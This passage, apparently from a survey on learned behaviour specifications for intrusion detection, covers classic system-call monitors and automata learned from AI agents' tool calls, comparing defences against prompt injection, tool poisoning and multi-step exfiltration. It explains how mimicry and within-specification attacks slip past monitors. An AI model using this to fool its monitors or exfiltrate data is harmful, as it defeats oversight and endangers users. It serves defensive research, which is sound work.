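Together, these examples include every trace in L∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on L∞. A learner that instead guesses L∞ early and keeps that guess will be wrong if the true limit is, say, three reads. No further example will correct it, because every trace with up to three reads also fits L∞.

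Legitimate traces will eventually reveal that a learned specification is too narrow, by causing a false positive, but they will never reveal that it is too broad. Examples of forbidden behaviour would help. Gold showed that a learner given both legitimate and forbidden examples, correctly labelled, can identify far larger classes of languages, including the class of all languages that finite automata can describe.

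The theorem still allows learning from positive examples if the learner considers only a suitably restricted class of languages. Window lists are restricted enough, because a fixed set of calls and a fixed window length allow only finitely many databases, so the database must eventually stop growing. But a real program's behaviour may not match any window list exactly. The learner then settles on the smallest set that a window list can describe and that contains everything the program does, and this set may also contain much that the program never does. Choosing a window length, a number of hidden states or a rule for merging states therefore means deciding in advance how far to generalise, and the recorded traces cannot show whether that decision was right.

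Having too little data is a different problem. The MIT print jobs caused false positives partly because 700 jobs did not cover every ordinary way of printing, and 1,400 jobs covered more. Gold's learner never lacks data in this sense. Suppose the program in the earlier example only copies files and exchanges messages in the two ways shown. Recording it for another ten years would not change the database of two-call windows, and the monitor would still accept the trace that sends a file.

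### Adding knowledge of what is dangerous

Something other than the recorded traces has to limit the generalisation, and knowledge about security is an obvious candidate. Ko, who had written his earlier specifications by hand, tried this in a patent application, *Automatically generating valid behavior specifications for intrusion detection* (Ko, 2002). His method uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for general logical rules to explain particular facts. The facts here are the individual operations in a program's valid runs, with details such as the file's path, owner and permissions. The method ignores the order of the operations.

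His example is `ping`, a program that checks whether another computer is reachable. In the recorded operations, it read five files in the system directory `/etc`. Every user may read four of them, such as the list of known hosts, but the fifth was a protected file called `spwd.db`. The simplest rule that allows all five reads is that `ping` may read anything in `/etc`. An attacker who had taken control of `ping` could then read the master password file without violating the specification.

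Ko therefore gives each candidate rule a score that rewards it for explaining the record and penalises it for allowing too much:

f = e − (g + p + c)

Here e is the number of valid runs in which the rule covers at least one operation. The generality g is the share of the system's files and other objects that the rule makes accessible, p is the privilege of the most sensitive operation it allows, and c is its length. Ko rescales g and p to make them comparable with e. The learner picks a valid operation that no rule covers yet, tries rules from the most general to the most specific, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this until every valid operation is covered. It also rejects any rule that covers a known invalid operation, but Ko designed it to work without such examples because records of attacks are scarce.

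For `ping`, the desired result is two rules, one allowing the program to read files in `/etc` that everyone may read and one allowing it to read `spwd.db`. These rules are much closer to what an expert would write than a list of 1,318 windows is, and an administrator can read and correct them, which is hardly possible with the list.

People still have to supply a good deal, including the privilege value of every operation and the vocabulary for the rules, such as the notion of a file that everyone may read. The learner also allows `ping` to access the protected file because that access occurred, without checking whether `ping` needs it. An expert might have investigated. The design is well argued, but the application reports no test results to show how many attacks the learned rules would catch.

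Sekar, Gupta and colleagues divided the work between expert and learner differently in their 2002 network monitor. They wanted to combine the strengths of written specifications and anomaly detection, because specifications had done less well against probing, in which an attacker explores which machines and services exist, and denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a machine. Specifications have trouble with these attacks because an attacker can carry out both using messages that are individually valid.

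In the Sekar system, an expert first writes a state machine for the network protocol, the rules by which computers exchange messages. According to the patent on the method, the system then learns how often each transition of the state machine occurs and what values the machine's variables take when it does. It raises an alarm when the observed figures fall outside set limits.

Suppose a client asks a server to open a connection and never completes it. Connections do sometimes fail, so the protocol has to allow this and the written state machine includes a transition for it. If that transition normally occurs a few times a minute and suddenly occurs thousands of times, its frequency reveals the attack even though every trace is within the specification. The expert has already taken the order of messages from the protocol, so the learner doesn't have to generalise about it. The detector can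 still raise false alarms when a network outage makes many honest connections fail at once, because the expected frequencies describe past traffic and not what the protocol allows.

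## Which attacks did specifications of program behaviour miss?

Ko wanted each run of the password-changing program `passwd` to change only the entry of the user who started it. His monitor could not enforce this rule because the audit trail recorded that `passwd` had opened the password file for writing, but not what it wrote. A run that replaced another user's password could have left the same records as an ordinary one.

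A general argument lies behind this case. Let r be a run of a program, meaning everything that happens in it, and let T(r) be the trace that the monitor reads. P is again the permitted set. The argument has two premises:

1. The monitor accepts a run r if T(r) ∈ P and reports it otherwise.
2. At least one harmful run h has T(h) ∈ P.

A within-specification attack is one whose trace lies inside the permitted set. The monitor accepts such an attack, which is a false negative. A faster monitor would make the same error because it reads the same trace. Further training helps only if it removes that trace from the permitted set.

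### How well the premises hold

The first premise is close to a definition, but a monitor can check more than the log. Ko suggested "active diagnosis", in which the monitor would read the password file after each change and check its contents. T(r) would then include those contents. The premise would still hold, but some harmful runs would no longer look ordinary.

Ko also assumed that the audit data were genuine. An attack that produces the same audit trail from a different source may escape his monitor.

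The second premise, that attacks leave the permitted set, can be true for some programs and attacks and false for others. Ko's specification for the finger service is so restrictive that an attacker who stays within it can do little more than read public files. In the tests in *Experiences with Specification Based Intrusion Detection*, handwritten specifications caught both known and unknown attacks, which also suggests that many attacks leave the permitted set.

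An attacker who knows the specification may try to do only what it allows, which security researchers call mimicry. Wagner and Soto (2002) found that such an attacker can sometimes still achieve their goal through system calls that the monitor classifies as normal.

An attacker's goal is a poor guide to whether a monitor will detect the attack. *A defense-centric taxonomy based on attack manifestations* (Killourhy, Maxion and Tan, 2004) sorted 25 attacks by the anomalies they cause in monitored data. This grouping was better at predicting which attacks a detector would catch than a well-known grouping by goals, such as gaining superuser rights. A monitor that catches one attempt to gain superuser rights may therefore miss another that leaves different traces.

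### Broad specifications and thin traces

A harmful run can produce a permitted trace for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

The specification may be incomplete, lacking a rule that would exclude the trace. The monitor then accepts T(h) even though no legitimate run produces it. For example, the simple automaton derived from source code accepted *open, write, start program*. Wagner and Dean pointed out such impossible paths themselves, and their pushdown automaton rejects this one from the same system calls. A better specification can thus remove the false negative without causing a false positive. However, it is hard to know when to stop looking for missing rules. Ko wrote that researchers still needed a method for determining whether a set of specifications was adequate for a system.

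In other cases the trace records too little. Some legitimate run g then produces exactly the same trace as the harmful run:

T(g) = T(h)

Any specification for these traces must accept both runs or reject both, so the monitor makes an error either way. Neither an expert nor a learner can avoid this error without more information.

The `passwd` rule failed for this reason. Ko's first specification for `rdist` has a similar gap. The monitor has no record of which files the user asked to update, so it cannot tell a requested update in the home directory from one that an attacker caused.

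Ko's third example is the `login` program, which checks a user's password and then starts a command shell. If somebody planted a version that admits certain users without a proper check, its file accesses would still be consistent with the specification, because the fault lies in a comparison inside the program. A monitor of tool calls has much the same problem with the assistant described earlier, which marks a deadline notice as read.

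Some attacks leave no record. Ko mentions passive wiretapping, which changes nothing on the monitored system. His prototype also logged only successful operations, so it could not detect an attacker's failed attempts.

Feng, Kolesnikov and colleagues write in *Anomaly Detection Using Call Stack Information* (2003) that a monitor with a complete specification of a program's intended behaviour, and the ability to check it precisely, would detect every attack that makes the program deviate from that behaviour. They add that most monitors fall short of this, so some attacks can always evade them. Their own remedy was to have the monitor also read the program's call stack.

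### Reading the call stack

*On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2004) calls monitors "gray-box" if they observe system calls and also look at some of the program's internal state. One useful part of that state is the call stack, which holds the return addresses of all functions that have not yet finished.

In the earlier example, two parts of a server share a log function, and their writes to the log look identical in a trace of system calls. Their call stacks differ, because the log function returns to a different place in each case.

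The monitor built by Feng and colleagues reads all the return addresses at every system call. It compares them with those from the previous call to work out which functions the program has left and entered in between, and treats the result as a path. During training it stores every address and path that occurs. Later it raises an alarm in any of these cases:

- It cannot read the stack, which suggests that something has corrupted it.
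- The stack contains an unknown return address.
- A known location in the code makes the wrong system call.
- The path from the previous system call is unknown.

In the training runs, once the server had opened a file and written to the log, it always closed the file next. The monitor would therefore report *open, write, start program*, where the server starts the second program instead.

Feng and colleagues compared their call-stack monitor with the automaton of Sekar, Bendre and colleagues, which records the location of each system call but not the rest of the stack. Both monitors detected three then-recent attacks that gain superuser rights. Feng's group then built two attacks to exploit the lack of stack information in earlier monitors. The call-stack monitor detected both attacks, while the Sekar automaton, a window list and both of Wagner and Dean's models detected neither. Feng's group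 had no working copy of Wagner and Dean's models and worked out the results for them by hand.

The pushdown automaton's failure is the most instructive of these results because a better model of the code would not have prevented it. The automaton can only infer the stack from the system calls, and in these attacks the calls matched those of a legitimate run. Reading the actual stack exposed the attacks. The two attacks show that this gap exists, but Feng's group designed them for that purpose, so they don't show how often attackers can use it.

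More information can also mean more false positives, because more details may vary between honest runs. Feng and colleagues expected somewhat more false positives than with the Sekar automaton, but in their tests on a file-transfer server the two rates were almost equal. After training on more than a million system calls, their monitor produced no false positives. But the activity came from scripts that imitated users uploading and downloading files, with only a slightly different mix in testing than in training, and real users would probably be less predictable.

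A monitor can also use stack information without learning from recorded runs. Wagner and Dean's precise model was far too slow for this. Feng and colleagues recount that it added more than 40 minutes per transaction for half of the programs tested. Giffin presents the Dyck model, which specifies both the permitted sequences of system calls and the changes to the stack where one function calls another. It was about ten times as precise as an automaton that ignores the stack, and it ran about as fast as the automaton when a technique limited the work of following stack changes.

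Feng's monitor checks the program only when it makes a system call, so it can miss what an attack does between two calls. It also accepts an attack that diverts the program to another path seen in the training runs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attack evades all the methods they compared if it changes neither the sequence of system calls nor the return addresses.

### Following data from one call to the next

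Specifications of program behaviour can miss attacks that alter only data. Chen and colleagues (2005) showed that an attacker can corrupt a program's security-critical data without changing its control flow and achieve the same results as by injecting code. The program may make its system calls in the usual order and from the usual places, but with arguments that serve the attacker.

Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar (2006), in *Dataflow anomaly detection*, therefore built a learner that analyses system-call arguments. Earlier learners had mostly gathered statistics about each argument separately. Theirs finds relations between the arguments of different system calls, such as two calls that always refer to the same file.

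Their example is `tar`, a program that packs files into an archive. The learned model can express the rule that `tar` reads only files inside the directory that the user named on the command line. If a user asks `tar` to pack `/home/ann/photos` and it also reads a file in `/home/ann/letters`, it breaks this rule, even though the order of calls is normal and the same file name might be legitimate in another run. A rule about file names alone would have to allow both directories in every run or always forbid one of them, whereas the learned rule allows whichever directory the user named for that run.

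Ko had written a relation of this kind by hand in his specification for `rdist`, which allowed the program to change the permissions only of files it had created. Learning such relations brings some of that precision to programs for which nobody has written a specification.

The learner can be added to most existing models of the order of calls, and it benefits from them because they distinguish calls that it would otherwise pool. For example, `tar` opens both the files it reads and the archive it writes, which may be in a different directory. The rule about the user's directory would fail if these calls were pooled, but with the order model the learner can learn a separate relation for each.

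A trace must then satisfy both the order model and the data relations. Adding relations can only make the monitor reject more traces, so it may reduce false negatives but may also increase false positives. A relation that held in every training run may have been a coincidence. For example, if users always happened to save their archives in the directory they were packing, the learner could mistake this habit for a requirement.

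Bhatkar and colleagues report that their relations between arguments revealed many attacks that earlier approaches missed. They say that monitors that ignore arguments have weaknesses against several kinds of attack, including attacks on security-critical data, attacks that redirect a program through a symbolic link, and mimicry. But relations between file names would not have solved Ko's problem with `passwd`, because they describe which file a program used, not what it wrote there.

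Cavallaro and Sekar (2011) addressed part of this gap. They observe that previous system-call monitors all ignored the data passed to operations such as reading and writing, so one versatile form of mimicry attack could defeat them. Their monitor adds taint tracking, which marks data from untrusted sources and follows it through the program. They also use rules about tainted data to filter common attacks out of the training traces, so that the monitor does not learn to treat them as normal.

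A taint mark shows where data came from, but that is not always enough to decide whether the program should use it. When `passwd` writes a new password, the user has typed it whether the change is honest or harmful. To distinguish the two cases, the monitor must also check whose entry the program changed.

### Why information flow escapes a monitor of single runs

Each of these monitors misses fewer attacks by recording more of what a program does, but even a monitor that records everything has limits. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by following a program step by step and stopping it when it is about to violate one.

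Schneider defines a security policy as a condition on the whole set Π of runs that a program can produce. A monitor that judges each run by itself can enforce the policy only if it has the form

Policy(Π) holds if and only if p(σ) is true for every run σ in Π

where p is a test on a single run. The test also has to meet two requirements:

- If p rejects the beginning of a run, it must reject every continuation too. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor cannot wait for later steps to put things right.
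- If p rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that satisfy all these conditions are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Schneider proved that his monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file is a safety property, and a two-state automaton can enforce it. The first state allows everything. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to the second state, which has no transition for sending a message. If the program tries to send one, the monitor stops it.

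A guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, because a wait might still end however long it has lasted. Schneider points out that setting a maximum waiting time would make it one. But a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can stop a program from sending a message, but it cannot keep the maximum waiting time from running out.

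Information flow fails at the first condition, since it is not a test on single runs. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints one bit that anybody can read. Here are two such programs:

| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A prints a random bit | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| B prints the secret | 0 | 1 |

Program A reveals nothing about the secret, while program B reveals all of it. If a run consists of the secret and the output, every run of B is also a possible run of A, so a monitor that accepts all the runs of A must also accept all the runs of B.

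A more detailed trace would distinguish these two programs by showing how each one produced its output, but a trace of a single run would still miss some leaks. If a program sends a message when the secret is 1 and does nothing when it is 0, an observer who knows the program can learn that the secret is 0 when no message arrives. The observer can infer this only because the program would have acted differently with a different secret, and a record of what it did in this run cannot show what it would have done in another.

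Tools that analyse a program before it runs can consider all its possible runs, so Schneider excluded them from his result. He left open how much more they could enforce.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that is a safety property, such as the ban on sending after reading. Information-flow control for AI agents also relies on such enforceable restrictions. Schneider warns that a stricter policy may forbid runs that leak nothing, and notes that the most extreme policy would forbid every run. The ban on sending after reading, for example, would stop a mail program from delivering a message it had just read from its own queue on disk.

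## How is an automaton learned from an agent's tool calls?

Praetor, the monitor from the customer-service example, learns an automaton from an agent's tool calls, and a gateway then enforces it. Dang traces Praetor to the work of Forrest's group on short windows of system calls. Those windows left out the calls' arguments, which would be a poor choice for an agent because an email to a customer and an email to an attacker use the same tool. Praetor therefore learns rules for arguments as well as order.

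Dang designed Praetor for agents with one narrow job and a small, stable set of tools. Such agents tend to repeat a limited number of call sequences, which keeps the automaton small.

### States and transitions

The operator first collects traces from runs without attacks. For each call in each trace, the learner forms a state from the name of the tool and the names of up to w tools that the agent called just before it:

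sⱼ = (tⱼ, (tⱼ₋w, …, tⱼ₋₁))

By default, w is 3. When one state directly follows another in a trace, the learner adds a transition between them and stores the arguments of the call that caused it.

Suppose that in every recorded run the customer-service agent reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email. The automaton then has four states:

| State | Latest tool | Tools before it | Possible next tool |
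|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | none (start of session) | none | `read_ticket` |
| s₁ | `read_ticket` | none | `write_summary` |
| s₂ | `write_summary` | `read_ticket` | `send_email` |
| s₃ | `send_email` | `read_ticket`, `write_summary` | none |

Praetor merges two points in the traces when their last four tool names are the same. If some recorded sessions continued with a second ticket, the second `read_ticket` would get its own state, because three other calls precede it. The automaton learner of Sekar, Bendre and colleagues could instead use code locations to decide which steps to merge.

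Each state covers up to four consecutive calls, and a transition adds a fifth. Praetor's order rules are therefore a list of permitted five-call windows, with shorter ones at the start of a session. They generalise in the same way as Forrest's windows: if two recorded workflows share a stretch of four calls, the automaton also accepts a trace that begins like one and ends like the other. Dang chose this generalisation to reduce false positives.

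The learner then removes states for which it has little evidence. It deletes every state with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions, along with the transitions into it, and repeats this until no such state remains. This can exclude rare workflows from the permitted set even though they are in the record.

Taken literally, the rule would delete s₃ in the example, because the last state of a workflow has no outgoing transitions. It would then delete s₂ and s₁, and the gateway would block everything. The actual program presumably keeps final states, since Dang reports an automaton with 450 states and 620 transitions for a customer-service agent with 15 tools.

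### Guards on arguments

The learner gives each remaining transition a guard, which is a test that the call's arguments must pass. It derives the guard from the arguments stored for that transition, using a method that depends on the argument type.

For a number, the guard accepts anything from 5% below the smallest recorded value to 5% above the largest. If recorded refunds ranged from £20 to £200, it would accept £19 to £210. For a category, such as a ticket's priority, it accepts only recorded values.

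Free text is harder, because legitimate texts rarely repeat word for word. Praetor uses a small language model that turns each text into an embedding, a vector of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The learner averages the recorded vectors e⁽ʲ⁾ to obtain a centre ē and sets a radius

r = maxⱼ D(e⁽ʲ⁾, ē) + 0.05

where D is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The guard accepts a new text if its distance from the centre is at most r. Since r depends on the most distant example, a single odd text in the record can widen the guard considerably.

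Similarity of meaning can be an unreliable test for some arguments. For example, two file paths can have similar embeddings even though one leads to a public file and the other to a private one. Praetor therefore requires an exact match with a recorded value when the argument's name matches a listed sensitive pattern, such as names ending in `_path`. People have to write and maintain that list, so this part of the specification depends on expert knowledge.

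Praetor's guards test each argument separately, so they cannot require, for example, that the email go to the customer who wrote the ticket. The learner that Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar built for system calls could find such relations between the arguments of different calls.

### Checking a call

While the agent works, the gateway keeps track of the current state of each session. When the agent calls tool t with arguments p in state s, the transition function gives the next state:

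δ(s, (t, p)) = δ_struct(s, t) if δ_struct(s, t) is defined and guard(s, t, p) is true; otherwise δ is undefined.

Here δ_struct contains the order rules. If δ is defined, the gateway forwards the call and moves to the new state. Otherwise it blocks the call, logs it and returns an error to the agent. The session stays in its old state, so an honest agent can try a different call.

In the attack from the customer-service example, the session is in s₁ after the agent reads the ticket. The agent then calls `send_email` with the attacker's address. No recorded run went straight from s₁ to an email, so δ_struct(s₁, `send_email`) is undefined and the gateway blocks the call regardless of its arguments. If the agent had written a summary first, the session would be in s₂, where the order rules allow an email and only the guards could stop the call.

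In Dang's tests, a check took about 2.2 milliseconds, most of it spent computing embeddings. The size of the automaton hardly affects the speed because the gateway looks up the transition directly.

### A comparison with a stateless monitor

Dang compared Praetor with Aegis, a stateless firewall, which judges each call without regard to earlier ones. Aegis mostly uses signature-based detection. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how the firewall extracts all the text from a call's arguments and searches it for 22 patterns, such as signs of a database attack. The firewall also checks the call against the operator's policies, and can allow it, block it or hold it until a person decides.

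Yuan and colleagues report that, in their own tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack pattern.

Dang took the attacks from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a collection of simulated scenarios for testing agents. Three of the scenarios have structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. In each one, every defence faced 1,000 attempts from each of five families of attack. The comparison also included PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter injected instructions out of the agent's input. These are the attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the three scenarios:

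| Attack family | No defence | PromptArmor | Aegis | Praetor | Praetor and Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 86.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect injection | 78.1 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Multi-step exfiltration | 89.5 | 75.0 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3 | 38.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| All five | 79.0 | 32.9 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

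Praetor's overall rate is 2.2%, much better than Aegis's 12.8%. About two-thirds of the gap comes from multi-step exfiltration, in which the agent leaks data through a series of calls. The two did equally well on direct injection. Using them together worked best, which makes sense because Aegis examines the content of a call, while Praetor mainly examines its context.

The comparison favours Praetor in one respect, because Praetor had learned from 400 traces of normal work, while Aegis used general patterns meant for any agent. Dang tested version 1.2.0 of Aegis, but it's unclear whether that release matches the system that Yuan and colleagues describe. Dang says it has a statistical baseline of the previous seven days' behaviour, whereas Yuan and colleagues list behavioural profiling as future work. The two papers also link to different code repositories.

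The normal traces came from ToolBench, a separate collection of tasks that use web services, so attack traces may differ from normal ones for reasons unrelated to the attack. In the customer-service scenario, 42% of the exfiltration attempts ended in a tool that was missing from the automaton, compared with 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system automation. A plain list of permitted tools would have stopped these attempts too. Praetor blocked the rest, which were the majority in all three scenarios, because the tool came at the wrong point in the sequence.

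The benchmark makes the figures hard to compare with others. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) classifies it as a simulation, in which agents do not run their tools. The benchmark's attack categories include prompt injection, memory poisoning, backdoors and mixed attacks, which don't match Dang's five families. The benchmark also has a revised version, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results on both the original and the revision. Dang also does not name the language model behind the agents, although Shaikh and Montaruli found that the success of tool poisoning depends heavily on the model.

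### How much history a state needs

Dang varied w from 1 to 5 to see how much history the states should contain. The test included a set of attacks, called context-sequential, that each begin with three harmless calls that follow a valid workflow and end with a harmful one.

| Earlier tools in each state (w) | Attack success, all five families | Attack success, context-sequential | Harmless tasks that failed |
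|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 100% | not reported |
| 2 | 8.5% | 45% | not reported |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | not reported | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | not reported | 7.1% |

With a history of only one earlier tool, Praetor did slightly worse than Aegis. Longer histories split the automaton into more states, each with fewer examples, so the learner prunes more legitimate behaviour. Harmless tasks therefore fail more often at w = 4 and w = 5, while the attack success rate hardly falls.

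The sharp drop at w = 3 on the context-sequential attacks may partly reflect how Dang built them. After three opening calls, a state with w = 3 contains the whole session so far, so the automaton accepts the fourth call only if a recorded session began with exactly these four tools. With w = 2, it also accepts the call if the same four tools occurred in the middle of a session. But the rate for the five families also levels off at w = 3, so three looks like a sensible default for these workflows.

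In the table, all the context-sequential attacks succeeded at w = 1, although only 94% succeeded with no defence. The 100% may be the share of attacks that the automaton accepted, whether or not they achieved their goal. If so, the guards on arguments stopped none of them, and the order rules alone account for the improvement at w = 3.

### What the zeros measure

Dang created 200 context-sequential attacks to show why stateless monitors fail, and in the structured workflows Aegis let 75% of them succeed. Praetor let none succeed, but the test guaranteed this result because every attack ended with a transition absent from the automaton, which Praetor had to block. Dang acknowledges that Praetor blocked the attacks "by design".

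The result would have been the same however many attacks were tested, so the confidence interval Dang gives for it, from 0% to 1.8%, is meaningless. The test shows a weakness in Aegis, but it doesn't measure how Praetor handles attacks inside its permitted set, because the test included no such attacks.

The zero for multi-step exfiltration is more informative because those attacks came from the benchmark. All 3,000 of them called a missing tool or a tool at the wrong point. Evidently, attackers who had never seen the automaton were unlikely to follow its order rules by accident.

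Attacks from the other families succeeded against Praetor in 2% to 4% of attempts. The gateway must have accepted every call the successful attacks needed, so these were within-specification attacks. The overall rate of 2.2% therefore measures how often the benchmark's attacks happened to fit the permitted set. Dang separately tested an attacker who deliberately tries to fit it.

### Less predictable agents

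Praetor did worse with two agents whose tasks are more open-ended. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent, which brings the average over all five scenarios to 5.6%. Even multi-step exfiltration succeeded in 4.5% and 6.8% of attempts, respectively. Dang gives no rates for Aegis with these two agents, so it is unclear whether Praetor outperforms it there too.

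Dang attributes the higher rates to more varied behaviour, so the automaton has to permit more. The number of tools doesn't explain the difference, because the agent for operating-system automation has 45 tools and a rate of 3.2%, while the travel planner has a higher rate with only 32 tools.

The order rules may be only part of the reason. The customer-service automaton has about 1.4 transitions per state and the research agent's about 1.5, yet the attack success rate is eight times as high for the research agent. The research agent's arguments probably vary more too, which would widen the guards. Guards can greatly affect attack success. When Dang switched off the embedding test, the success rate of tool poisoning rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. No test separates the effect of the order rules from that of the guards for the open-ended agents.

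### Automata that predict failure

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) instead learn automata to predict whether an agent will fail at its task and what it will do next. They use twelve public datasets with 184 to 8,337 traces each, from tasks such as fixing software, browsing the web and serving customers. Their traces can include messages and tool responses as well as tool calls, and a program turns each of these into one of 6 to 42 symbols.

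The learner merges all points in the traces that follow the same symbol. Each state except the start state then represents the latest symbol, so the automata have only 7 to 43 states. The learner then drops transitions that occurred only once, unless a state has no other outgoing transition.

Suppose a coding agent produces the trace *user, search, edit, search, execute*. The two searches become one state, so the automaton accepts any number of rounds of searching and editing. It also accepts *user, search, execute*, with no edit. The automaton is in effect a list of allowed two-step windows, which is much looser than Praetor's five-step windows.

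The automata still captured much of the order in the traces. On average, they followed at least 99.7% of the steps in new traces, and on the datasets tested they rejected at least 99.9% of traces whose symbols Cho and colleagues had shuffled. Small changes were harder to detect. The automata accepted 2% to 39% of traces with a single symbol removed, depending on the dataset. The attack on the customer-service agent produces this kind of change, since the agent leaves out the summary.

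Cho and colleagues also calculate how many traces such a learner needs. Let r be the number of transitions to discover, and suppose that each appears in a random trace with probability at least p. If the traces are independent, the learner will have seen every transition with probability at least 1 − ε once the number of traces N satisfies

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/ε)

For a dataset from the coding agent SWE-agent, with r = 51, p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this gives 693 traces. The result is compatible with Gold's theorem because the learner converges on the pairs of symbols that the agent produces. It does not determine which traces the agent *should* produce, and the traces here include failed runs.

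Cho and colleagues use the AUROC to measure how well a risk score predicts failure. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scoring runs by how much of each the automaton could follow also gave about 0.5, so this measure predicted failure no better than guessing.

Predictions improved greatly when a classifier received more detail, such as how often the agent visited each state, how long its messages were and how often errors occurred there. It also received measures of how surprising the run was, such as the average

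CE = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ)

where T is the length of the trace and P(aₜ | qₜ) is the estimated probability of symbol aₜ in state qₜ. The AUROC on new traces then ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets. It was 0.89 on ATBench, the only one whose labels concern safety. Unlike Praetor's learner, this classifier needs examples of both good and bad runs.

On the customer-service datasets, successful and failed runs produced identical automata and differed only in how often each transition occurred. A monitor that only accepts or rejects traces with such an automaton therefore could not tell successful runs from failed ones. The network monitor of Sekar, Gupta and colleagues tracked frequencies for much the same reason.

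The early-warning results were less convincing. A simple monitor for repetitive behaviour flagged failing SWE-agent runs after about a third of their steps, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.904. Because 84% of the runs failed, flagging every run would have scored slightly higher, at 0.914.

Cho and colleagues had the language model GPT-4.1-mini predict an agent's next step using either the automaton's transition probabilities or typical workflows from an earlier method, Agent Workflow Memory. Accuracy was higher with the probabilities on all eight datasets compared, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. In five datasets, knowing only the previous symbol reduced the average uncertainty about the next one from 2.44 to 0.93 bits. Agents are evidently quite predictable, which should help in learning order rules from their traces.

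The order of calls also seems to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the model. In three customer-service datasets with traces from four models, an automaton learned from one model could follow 96% to 99% of another model's steps on average, so an operator who switched models might be able to keep most of a learned automaton. A gateway that blocks every unfamiliar call would still interrupt some runs.

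### Are agents really automata?

Dang also cites a theoretical result to support the approach. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a control program in which a language model chooses, partly at random, among the actions the software permits. They prove that if the agent's memory is bounded, a finite automaton accepts exactly the traces that the agent has some chance of producing.

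A finite Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition, then describes how likely each trace is. If the probabilities of some events, such as a tool's responses, are unknown, a Markov decision process replaces the chain and allows worst-case calculations.

Such a model makes it possible to calculate the probability that an agent ever reaches an unsafe state. One of the examples is an agent that books flights and should ask for confirmation first. Suppose that once it has all the details, it books without asking with probability 0.02 and otherwise asks. In a quarter of cases the user then changes the details, which returns the agent to the same state, and in the rest the user settles the matter. The probability x of an unconfirmed booking satisfies

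x = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 × x

so x is about 0.026. An injected instruction could change the 0.02, however, so an estimate from ordinary runs would not hold during an attack.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has a finite set of possible observations and actions. Arguments with unlimited possible values, such as free text, must fall into a finite number of classes.
- Everything that persists between steps and can affect later decisions has a bounded size and is part of the state.
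- If the model treats two situations as the same state, the software must permit the same next steps in both.
- The language model gives every permitted action a probability above zero.

The assumption about memory does not hold for an agent that can write any number of notes or files and reread them at will. Koohestani and colleagues show that such an agent can simulate any computer program, so no general method can determine whether it will ever reach an unsafe state. Limiting the agent's storage or number of steps makes the analysis possible again.

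Even when the assumptions hold, the automaton may be far too large to learn. A language model's context window, the text it can process at once, counts as bounded memory. A window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^500,000 possible contents. The theorem is no reason to think that the last four tool names can replace the full contents of the window.

The theorem also doesn't justify a narrow permitted set. In a basic agent loop, the software lets the model call any tool at any step, and by the last assumption each of these calls has some chance of occurring. The automaton in the theorem therefore accepts every sequence of tools, including an email to the attacker right after the ticket.

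## How are rules about conditions and arguments learned from an agent's traces?

Praetor's guards test each argument of a call separately. They could learn that a clinic's agent often sends patients to orthopaedics, but not that it should do so only for complaints such as knee pain. Such a rule has a condition and an action, and usually connects two calls, because the agent looks up the symptom in one and selects the department in another.

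Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar learned relations between system calls by comparing values such as file names. Comparing text would not connect "knee pain" to "orthopaedics", because that link requires some medical knowledge. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gets this knowledge from a language model.

TraceAegis reads gateway logs that contain every call's arguments and response. It needs neither the agent's instructions nor its reasoning, which operators often cannot obtain. It examines a trace after the run and flags it for investigation, so it detects attacks but does not prevent them.

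### Sorting tools into levels

In the clinic example, the agent calls one tool to get a list of valid symptom keywords and another to turn symptoms into recommended departments. Each of the 18 departments then has its own tool, which returns a checklist for the visit. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch those two checklists in either order:

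- keywords, recommend, orthopaedics, psychiatry
- keywords, recommend, psychiatry, orthopaedics

A learner that stored whole sequences would treat these as separate workflows, and the number of sequences would grow quickly with the number of departments. TraceAegis avoids this by giving every tool a level. A tool's initial level is the earliest position at which it appears in any trace. TraceAegis then goes through the traces repeatedly and moves tools to earlier levels until no trace goes from a later level to an earlier one. In the example, the keyword tool ends up on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and both departments on level 3.

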